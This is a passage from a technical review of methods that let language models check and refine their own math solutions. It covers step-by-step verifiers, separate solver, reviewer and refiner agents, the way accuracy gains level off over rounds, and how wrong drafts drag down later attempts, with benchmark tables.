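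P ⊨ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

If the claims also cover everything a correct and complete answer requires, the answer is right. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the list omits nothing important and that the checker never passes a false claim. Meeting these two conditions is the difficult part of reviewing a solution.

In practice, these assumptions often fail. Of 680 final solutions in the experiments, 592 had passed every check, and about 176 of those still had wrong answers. One problem was to find all possible remainders when an expression in n is divided by 32. The model Qwen3.6-35B tried n from 1 to 50 and added the missing remainders to its list. The checker tried the same 50 values, found that the list matched, and passed it. Both computed the remainders correctly, but neither showed that 50 values were enough. At n = 51, the remainder is 28, which was not on the list.

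### What AGPV's accuracy shows

Zou and colleagues tested AGPV on 170 competition problems with four models, for a total of 680 model-problem pairs. All methods except one baseline corrected the same initial solutions. The table includes Self-Refine, the strongest baseline, and ProgCo-Py, which uses programs to check answers and guide corrections.

| Model | Initial | Self-Refine | ProgCo-Py | AGPV |
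|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8 | 51.2 | 48.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.5 | 30.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 |
| Mean | 42.2 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 63.8 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

AGPV beat Self-Refine by 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 17.4), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It corrected 152 wrong answers and made five right ones wrong. It also used about two and a half times as many tokens as Self-Refine on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model on which Zou and colleagues compared token use.

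The initial scores look low for models released in 2026 because all four models were run with thinking, the long chain of thought before an answer, switched off. The results therefore apply to models without much of their usual ability to check their own work.

The gain also can't be credited to location alone, because AGPV adds Python, completeness checks and written explanations, and Zou and colleagues do not report a version that removes only the location. The comparison with ProgCo-Py suggests that access to Python isn't enough by itself. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ProgCo-Py ran Python almost ten times as often as AGPV and scored ten points lower. On GPT-5.6 Luna, however, it ran Python about once across all 170 problems, so that result is weak evidence about the value of tools.

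### An answer check against a step check

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a related system, comes closer to the missing test. It combines two checks. The answer check tests the final answer against the problem's conditions, for example by substituting it into an equation. The step check goes through ordered claims, as AGPV does, and locates the first that fails. BiVerify starts with the answer check and accepts a solution only when the same version passes both.

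They also ran each check alone, with the same initial solutions, Python tools and limit on rounds. The 170 problems come from the same five competitions and benchmarks as in the AGPV experiments.

| Model | Thinking | Initial | Answer check | Step check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
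| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 38.8 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 50.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 37.6 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
| Mean | | 45.6 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

*Accuracy in percent, from *BiVerify*.*

On average, the step check beat the answer check by seven points. It corrected 210 of 647 wrong answers, while the answer check corrected 119. It also spoiled slightly more of the 543 right answers, 22 compared with 15. Since both versions had the same tools, this seems to be good evidence that pointing to the faulty step helps.

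The step check produced 84 more right answers overall, but 70 of them came from GPT-5.4 mini with thinking off. Without that setting, the averages are 59.9% and 58.6%. The step check was ahead in three of the seven settings, behind in three and tied in one.

GPT-5.4 mini's result is also strange because, with the step check, the model scored higher with thinking off (70.6%) than with thinking on (63.5%). One possible explanation is that working through the claims let the model do reasoning that it had no room for when it wrote its first solution. In that case, much of the improvement would come from solving the problem again, and locating the faulty step would be a by-product.

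The two checks also test for different faults, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pointing to the faulty step either. Only the step check is designed to catch an answer that satisfies every condition in the problem but is incomplete. The answer check can reject a wrong answer without following a long argument in which a step check might miss the error. These differences would explain why using both checks did better on average than using either alone.

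DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking on is the setting closest to how people use strong models. It first solved 151 of the 170 problems. The answer check raised that to 152, the step check lowered it to 147, and using both left it at 151.

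## Does it matter that solving, reviewing and refining are done by separate agents?

"Separate agents" can mean four different arrangements, and each could help for a different reason.

| What is separate | How it works | What it might add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One model gets a different instruction for each role | Focus on one task at a time |
| Contexts | The reviewer reads the solution but not the conversation that produced it | Independence from the solver's reasoning |
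| Training | Copies of one model learn different roles | Skill at reviewing or refining |
| Models | Different models play the roles | Different knowledge and different mistakes |

### Separate prompts

Chen and colleagues tested whether MAgICoRe's separate prompts help by merging two of them, so that Llama-3-8B wrote its review and its new solution in a single response. After one round, the merged version scored 66.7% on MMLU and 44.8% on MATH, compared with 67.3% and 46.0% for separate roles. Each gap is about six problems and could easily be due to chance. The solver kept its own prompt in both versions, so the test covers only the split between reviewing and refining.

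There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from separate prompts alone. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that if every agent runs on the same model, one conversation can reproduce the workflow by switching instructions at each step. Each possible transcript has the same probability either way, as long as the model gets the same text and sampling settings at each step. Any benefit from separate agents must therefore come from what each call to the model includes or leaves out.

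Merging the roles into one conversation also saves computing. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, in what engineers call a KV cache, and can reuse them if the conversation continues. If Lₜ is the length of the context at step t, ΔLₜ is the part that is new, and gₜ is the number of tokens written, the costs are proportional to

Separate agents: Σ (Lₜ + gₜ)

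One conversation: Σ (ΔLₜ + gₜ)

Suppose a problem takes 200 tokens, a solution 1,000 and a review 300. Ignoring role prompts, a separate solver, reviewer and refiner would read 200, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, or 2,900 in total. In a single conversation, the model would read only the original 200, because it has already processed the rest while writing it. Both versions write the same number of tokens, and writing is usually slower than reading, so the overall saving is smaller than these figures suggest.

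### Separate contexts

A reviewer in a fresh context loses that saving but has a more independent view. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. Tsui inserted the same error either in the model's response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then replied to. In one example, a model stopped without correcting an inserted answer that 1 + 1 is 3, but corrected the same claim when it came from the user.

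Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time in the first condition and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and 448 PRM800K solutions with errors made by a language model. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

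This seems to be a strong argument for a separate reviewer, but a much simpler change, adding the word "Wait" after the error, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training on just 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models have already had this kind of training, so they probably gain less from having the error attributed to someone else.

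The 64.5% figure also overstates what a fresh context would add to most loops. Moving the error to the user's message changes its apparent author and also makes the model start a new turn, and Tsui's design can't separate the two effects. A loop that asks for a review in the same conversation already starts a new turn. The benefit was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when Tsui presented them as a user's text, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch the others. Still, models can also be lenient with errors that weren't planted. DeepSeek found that the generator in its proof-writing system, DeepSeekMath-V2, was lenient with its own proofs.

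### A fresh referee in Rethlas

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) built this kind of independence into Rethlas, a system for research mathematics described in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Its generation agent is both solver and refiner. It writes a proof as a series of lemmas and sends the proof to a verification agent, which checks the statements in order and looks up the cited theorems. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments.

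In the loop described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), the generator keeps its context from round to round, so it can build on partial results and avoid dead ends it has already tried. The verifier starts afresh with each submission and sees only the written proof and its references, because the generator's reasoning could distract it or make a weak step look better than it is on the page. The verifier returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The loop ends when both lists are empty.

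Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, and a second system, Archon, translated the proof into the formal language Lean so that a computer could check it. On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct proof in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro in its web interface produced a wrong one. These results show that the system works, but they don't isolate the effect of the verifier's fresh context, because Rethlas also has a search engine for mathematical theorems, a store of notes, and repeated attempts. A direct test would compare its verifier with one that also reads the generator's reasoning.

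The algebraic groups proof also shows that a fresh referee can miss a gap. Rethlas requires the generator to quote every outside theorem in full, but one theorem the proof needed was in a copyrighted book. The generator cited a survey instead, and the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof relied on.

### One agent to propose errors, another to confirm them

OSVerify splits the reviewer's own job in two. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. The system works like this:

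1. It divides the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is already too small to split.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full text always available. Its goal is to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms.
3. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and classes it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
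4. Each error's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts. The system rejects the solution if the highest score reaches a threshold.

For the yogurt solution with 60 ÷ 4 = 20, the proposer might output complaints about the division, a missing unit and the price of a pack. If these get 15, 1 and 0 "substantial" verdicts, the solution's score is 15/16, or 0.94. With only the complaint about the missing unit, the score would be 1/16, or 0.06. Giving trivial complaints a low score is useful in a loop, where they can lead the refiner to damage a right answer.

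Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They set each method's threshold to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, then measured how many invalid ones it rejected.

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
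| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

*Percentage of invalid solutions rejected, with gpt-oss-120b, from Nie and colleagues.*

The untrained version uses one model for both roles, so its gains come from dividing the task rather than from a second model's knowledge. Extra computing doesn't explain the gains either, because OSVerify also beat voting on FirstProof-Eval at every token budget tested. The exact figures are less certain, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test solutions, and a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one among 35 valid solutions. When they allowed none, the untrained version could not reject anything on Putnam100, while the trained version still rejected 85.8% of the invalid solutions.

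The model was better at judging single proposed errors than whole solutions from FirstProof-Eval. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating good cases from bad ones, it scored 0.90 on the proposed errors and 0.68 on the whole solutions. This supports the idea behind the design, although the 0.90 doesn't account for errors that the proposer never found.

### Separate training: MALT

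Prompting a model to review can't make it good at reviewing. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B as solver, reviewer and refiner. The difficulty in training them is credit assignment, since any of the three could have caused a wrong final answer.

MALT handles this with a tree of attempts. For each training problem, the solver writes three solutions, the reviewer writes three reviews of each, and the refiner writes three refined solutions for each review. This gives 27 final answers, which the system compares with the correct one. A refinement has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A review's value is the average over its three refinements, and a solution's value is the average over its three reviews. Any value above 0.5 counts as good.

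The table applies this to three invented reviews of the yogurt solution with 20 packs.

| Review | Right refinements out of 3 | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 ÷ 4 is 15, not 20." | 3 | 1.00 | Good |
| "Check the number of packs." | 2 | 0.67 | Good |
| "Everything looks correct." | 0 | 0.00 | Bad |

The solution's value is the average of these, 0.56, so MALT labels it good even though its answer is wrong. The solver is then trained on a faulty solution because the other two agents could usually repair it. This makes sense if the three agents always work together, but it could make the solver worse when used alone.

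All three copies first train on the good examples. The reviewer and refiner then go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs for the same input x, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻). It minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before DPO, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

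| Method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 84.25 | 74.50 | 49.50 |
| One model, vote | 86.75 | 75.75 | 52.50 |
| Three untrained roles, one pass | 84.75 | 77.50 | 51.75 |
| Three untrained roles, vote | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |
| Three roles trained on good examples only, vote | 86.75 | 76.00 | 53.75 |
| MALT's solver alone, vote | 84.75 | 78.75 | 54.00 |
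| MALT, one pass | 83.50 | 77.50 | 52.25 |
| MALT, vote | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Motwani and colleagues. Each vote is over three answers.*

The paper reports a relative gain of 15.66% on MATH, but this compares a vote over three passes through three models, nine calls in all, with one attempt by one model. The gain over untrained models in the same three roles, also with a vote, is 3.75 points. Without voting, MALT is half a point ahead of the untrained models on MATH, level on CommonSenseQA and 1.25 points behind on GSM8K. Motwani and colleagues explain that the trained models occasionally hallucinate and that voting removes these errors. The results are also noisy, with standard deviations of roughly 1 to 5.5 points across four random samples of questions.

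Training all three roles seems to help when the final answer is chosen by vote. Replacing any one of them with its untrained version lowered accuracy on MATH to between 54.25% and 55.25%. But a better solver can account for much of the gain in some cases. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, three untrained roles scored 60.5%, using DPO on the solver alone gave 68.75%, and one pass through MALT scored 71.0%. The baselines don't include a single model trained on all three roles, which is the comparison needed to show that separate copies matter.

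### Separate training: DPSDP

Yuan and Xie (2025) made that comparison in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*. Their method, DPSDP, trains an actor to solve and refine, and a critic to review. Both first learn from reviews and corrections written by a stronger model. The system then samples a solution, a review and a refinement for each problem, and generates eight alternatives at each of these three steps.

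DPSDP assigns credit more directly than MALT. It scores first solutions and refinements by whether their own answers are right, so a wrong first solution gets no credit for being easy to repair. It scores a review by whether the refinement that follows is right. It then trains the actor and the critic with DPO on pairs of better and worse outputs.

At test time, the actor writes a first answer and four refinements, and the system chooses the final answer by a vote over all five. With Ministral-8B on MATH, this raised accuracy from 58.2% for the first answer to 63.2%. The same loop reached 57.2% before DPO, 55.0% when both models trained only on successful examples, and 58.8% with a simpler form of DPO that compared whole attempts. A version that told the actor whether its last answer was right reached 65.4%.

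For the single-agent version, Yuan and Xie repeated the training with one model in both roles.

| Base model | Version | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Separate actor and critic | 63.2 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 27.0 |
| Ministral-8B | One model | 59.6 | 90.4 | 54.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate actor and critic | 58.4 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One model | 54.8 | 87.6 | 57.3 | 21.5 |

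*Accuracy in percent after a vote over five answers, from Yuan and Xie.*

Separate models were ahead in six of the eight comparisons, and by 18 problems out of 500 on MATH with each base model. This is the best evidence here for separate training, but the advantage isn't all due to better reviews. On MATH, the separate actor's first answers were better than the single model's by 1.2 points with Ministral and 2.4 with Llama. Two copies also have twice as many parameters to train and store. Yuan and Xie suggest that where the single model did better, learning to review had helped it avoid mistakes when solving.

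They also compared the loop with a vote over five independent answers, which reached only 59.2% on MATH with Ministral. But their voting rule counts a problem as correct only if at least three of the five answers are right. Five runs that gave $75, $75, $37.50, $150 and $60 would fail even if $75 were correct, although ordinary self-consistency would pick $75. If they used this rule for both methods, it probably hurt the independent answers more, because these tend to vary more than successive refinements of one solution.

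The actor and critic normally see only the latest answer. Showing them the full history lowered Ministral's accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 62.6%, a difference of three problems. They were trained without the history, so the unfamiliar input may have caused this small drop.

### Different models

A model that makes a mistake may accept the same mistake when it reviews the solution. In AGPV's problem about remainders, for example, the solver and the checker both stopped at n = 50. A different model might have tried 51, although it could also have been a worse reviewer overall.

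Controlled evidence on this is lacking. Danus, a larger system built from Rethlas agents, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to plan, GPT-5.5 to write proofs and GPT-5.5 Pro as an occasional adviser. According to Liu, it solved a problem about matroids on which three runs of Rethlas had failed. But Danus also ran seven agents for about five days, so its success can't be attributed to the mix of models. Danus's successor, Pharos, dropped the adviser. Nvidia's Nemotron proof loop falls between using one model and using several different ones, since it mixes checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training.

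One case suggests that how a review is organised can matter more than the variety of reviewers. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-open problem in number theory, twelve times in total without finding an error. OSVerify, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. Liu worked on both OSVerify and the proof, and a single success may not be typical.

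### One agent with the same budget

Separate agents usually use more computing than a single agent, which can make them look better than they are. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same number of thinking tokens. They also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Processing C can't add information about Y, so

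I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as agents that see only M. The inequality is sound, but it says little about mathematics problems. The problem statement already determines the answer, so the difficulty lies in working it out, and a review can help with that without adding any information.

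The experiments compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, using four models and questions that require several facts. At 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%. Debate, in which two agents answer and then criticise each other, averaged 38.0%, and a sequence of agents working through a plan averaged 37.6%. Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. Results for individual models and datasets varied more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset, debate and the sequence both scored 66.0%, compared with 60.0% for the single agent. The budgets may not have been equal in that case, because a single call to Gemini produced much less visible reasoning than its limit allowed.

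None of the five designs repeats a cycle of review and refinement, so these results are only indirect evidence about such loops. Tran and Kiela also expect separate agents to catch up with a single agent when its context becomes too long or noisy for it to use well. A research proof that takes hours and many failed attempts is closer to that situation than a factual question with a 500-token budget.

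## Do answers keep improving with more rounds?

Most of the improvement in accuracy usually comes in the first round, with little after the third, and some loops lose accuracy as they continue. The repair and damage rates explain why accuracy levels off, but a calculation that treats them as constant greatly overestimates the limit.

### A model with constant rates

Let aₜ be the share of answers that are right after t rounds, and suppose that every round has the same repair rate r and damage rate d. The formula for a single round then becomes

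aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − d) + (1 − aₜ)r

Accuracy stops changing when the loop damages as many answers as it repairs, so that ad = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives the level at which accuracy settles:

a* = r ÷ (r + d)

Each round multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − r − d, so

aₜ = a* − (1 − r − d)ᵗ(a* − a₀)

Suppose a solver starts at 50% accuracy, and each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy approaches 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to that limit. It reaches 57.5% after one round, 67.3% after three and 72.9% after five.

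The starting accuracy does not affect where accuracy settles. A solver that starts at 90% would fall towards the same 80%, so this loop would help only solvers that start below 80%. If an answer key prevents all damage, as in the 2023 experiments, d is 0 and accuracy climbs towards 100% for any repair rate above zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, including GSM8K and HumanEval. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and plotted the prediction against the measured results. Based on these graphs, they described the fit as close. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

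The test suited the formula well because the chances of repair and damage for any single question could not change from round to round. Each round repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. In a loop that keeps its history or writes a new review each time, those chances may change. Yang and colleagues tested only self-correction without outside feedback, and they note that real behaviour can be much more complex than their theory.

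Treating the average repair rate across a dataset as constant also assumes that the answers still wrong are as easy to repair as the ones the loop has already repaired.

### Why the forecast fails for AGPV

AGPV, which checks a solution's claims in order, shows how badly this assumption can fail. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, 287 of the 680 initial answers were right. Over up to three rounds, AGPV repaired 152 of the 393 wrong answers and damaged 5 of the right ones, which left 434 right. Treating the whole run as one round gives

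r = 152 ÷ 393 = 0.387

d = 5 ÷ 287 = 0.017

a* = 0.387 ÷ (0.387 + 0.017) = 0.96

The formula therefore predicts that AGPV would eventually get 96% of the answers right, and that a second run of the same length would raise its accuracy from 64% to 77%. Five damaged answers are too few to measure d precisely, but even ten would lower the predicted limit only to 92%.

The results after each round suggest a much lower limit. The table includes two of the methods that Zou and colleagues compared with AGPV.

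| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Repair rate | Damage rate | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGPV | 42.2 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 38.7 | 1.7 | 96 |
| Self-Refine | 42.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 17.3 | 4.5 | 79 |
| ProgCo-Py | 42.2 | 46.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 13.2 | 1.0 | 93 |

*Percentages over four models. The repair and damage rates cover all three rounds together.*

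AGPV's first round added 124 correct answers, its second 15 and its third 8. If the first round's rates had held, the second would have added about 80. ProgCo-Py also slowed quickly and gained only four answers in round 3, although its predicted limit is 93%. Self-Refine slowed less, with gains of 26, 16 and 13 answers.

The repair rate falls because a loop repairs the easier cases first. Suppose a loop starts with 100 wrong answers. In each round, it has a 60% chance of repairing each of the 50 easier ones and a 2% chance of repairing each of the other 50. The first round repairs 31 answers, nearly all from the easier half. The second repairs about 13 of the remaining 69, and the third about 6 of the remaining 56. The repair rate drops from 31% to 19% to 10%, even though the chance of repairing any particular answer has not changed.

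AGPV's results show the same pattern. Zou and colleagues grouped the 170 problems by how many of the four models solved them at the start. On the 82 problems that at most one model had solved, the models gave 303 wrong answers, and AGPV repaired about 92 more answers than it damaged, a net gain of 30% of the wrong answers. On the problems that two or three models had solved, there were 90 wrong answers, and the net gain was at least 55, or 61%. After the loop, about 86% of the remaining wrong answers came from the harder group.

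AGPV also stops working on a solution once it passes every check. Of the 246 answers that were wrong at the end, 176 had passed, so further rounds would not change them. Even if extra rounds corrected the other 70 and made no correct answers wrong, accuracy would rise only to 74%. More rounds therefore cannot achieve the predicted 96% unless the checker improves.

### MAgICoRe's later rounds

The MAgICoRe abstract says that, unlike the baselines, the system "continues to improve with more iterations". Chen and colleagues ran it for five rounds, and their figures support a more limited claim.

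| Method | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAgICoRe | Llama-3-8B | – | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Self-Refine, 40 runs | Llama-3-8B | 69.9 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| MAgICoRe | GPT-3.5 | – | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Self-Refine, 40 runs | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

*Average accuracy in percent over five datasets.*

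MAgICoRe improved up to the third round and then stopped. With GPT-3.5, it had lost most of the gains it made after the first round by the fifth, and finished only 0.2 points above its first-round result. On MATH, its accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell from 58.6% in round 3 to 57.6% in round 5, which is five fewer problems solved. Self-Refine with voting stayed near 70% with Llama-3-8B and declined slightly with GPT-3.5, so MAgICoRe benefited more from extra rounds.

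With Llama-3-8B, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points between the first and third rounds. Almost half of this gain came from the SAT questions, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, a difference of seven questions out of 220. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.8 on MATH, but barely changed on the two grade-school datasets. The default limit of three rounds was also the one that scored best on the test sets, so the headline results are slightly optimistic.

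Refinement may still have been working on hard problems when accuracy levelled off. MAgICoRe repeats a round only for problems that still fail its difficulty test, and selection by reward model scores can make a problem pass without repairing anything. The average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the loop couldn't repair the remaining problems or was no longer being run on them.

### Rounds with and without guidance

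MAgICoRe and AGPV both use an outside check or scorer to guide the refiner. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested refinement without that help in *REFINEBENCH*. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them.

Each model wrote a response and then had up to four rounds to revise it. In the unguided version, the model was not told about any faults and could stop when it chose. In the guided version, it was told each round which criteria its last response had failed.

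| Model | First response | After unguided rounds | After guided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

*Percentage of responses that met every criterion, from Lee and colleagues.*

Unguided rounds did little to improve any model's score. The largest gain was 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many models' scores fell slightly. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro think for longer raised its scores but did not make the extra rounds more useful.

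With guidance, all but the smaller models improved greatly, but the share of failing responses they repaired fell from round to round. GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 64.8%, 73.9%, 76.9% and then 79.0% over four rounds. Assuming no revision broke a passing response, it repaired 51% of its failing responses in the first round, 26% in the second, 11% in the third and 9% in the fourth. The hardest cases still remain until last, even when the feedback is exact.

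The guided scores also overstate how well models can refine, because language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and a failed criterion can therefore reveal part of the answer. In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist without being told which criteria it had failed, and its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one round and 75.8% after four. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make the changes but struggle to identify what needs changing. That seems right, but the checklist also tells the model what the task requires. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that putting such requirements in the first prompt can make refinement unnecessary, so it would be useful to test the model with the checklist in its first prompt.

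When the guided version revealed only half of the criteria, models fixed the faults those criteria covered but still struggled with the others. Therefore, if a reviewer finds only some of the errors, the refiner cannot be relied on to notice the rest.

DeepSeek-R1's results are further evidence against constant rates. In its first unguided round, 2.6% of judgements went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, compared with 19.1% and 8.1% in the second. The damage rate rose from about 6% to 43%. These judgements appear to be of individual checklist criteria, because only 8.1% of R1's first responses met a whole checklist. R1 also wrote 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first response, and by the third it mostly confirmed that its existing solution was sound.

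The results varied by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the AIME 2024 mathematics problems over several unguided rounds, although it gained 0.8 points on the full benchmark.

### How a wrong draft affects the next attempt

A refiner reads the earlier solution and can repeat its mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, science questions, general knowledge, predicting what code does, and a number puzzle.

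For each task, they took the three best open-weight models and kept only the problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. Each model then attempted the problems with no draft, one wrong draft, or two wrong drafts in its prompt. The drafts came from the three best models, so they were plausible, and a model sometimes received its own. The prompt included instructions to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a solution. Each model made 16 attempts per problem.

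| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | HMMT 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
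| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on the harder problems from two mathematics competitions, from Cheng and colleagues.*

One wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. That set has only ten problems, but open-weight models also lost accuracy on the larger sets. On 653 number puzzles, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78.3% to 41.6% and Nemotron-32B from 79.5% to 56.7%. Even GPT-5 lost about six points on both AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. A few small models did slightly better with wrong drafts on HMMT 2024, where their accuracy was already low.

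A model's repair rate is its accuracy when shown a wrong draft. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, the repair rate is 17.5% on problems that it solves 51.9% of the time from scratch. A loop that started at 51.9% accuracy with that repair rate would lose accuracy unless its damage rate were below about 16%.

When Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, using each solution as the draft for the next round, its accuracy gradually declined. The drafts could be right or wrong, so the decline was not just caused by bad drafts. Majority voting over independent samples steadily improved accuracy on the same problems.

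When a model retries a Game of 24 puzzle after reading a wrong draft, it keeps part of the draft's structure. The task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. An expression such as (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn the tree of a wrong draft into the tree of the new solution. Solutions written after reading the draft needed fewer edits than solutions written from scratch.

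Even when the model was told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer, accuracy stayed well below the level without a draft on every task except general knowledge. In attempts where the model itself had correctly judged the draft incorrect, Cheng and colleagues found that the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded their results without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5% on AIME 2024. So even when a reviewer correctly rejects a solution, the refiner may do worse than if it had never seen that solution.

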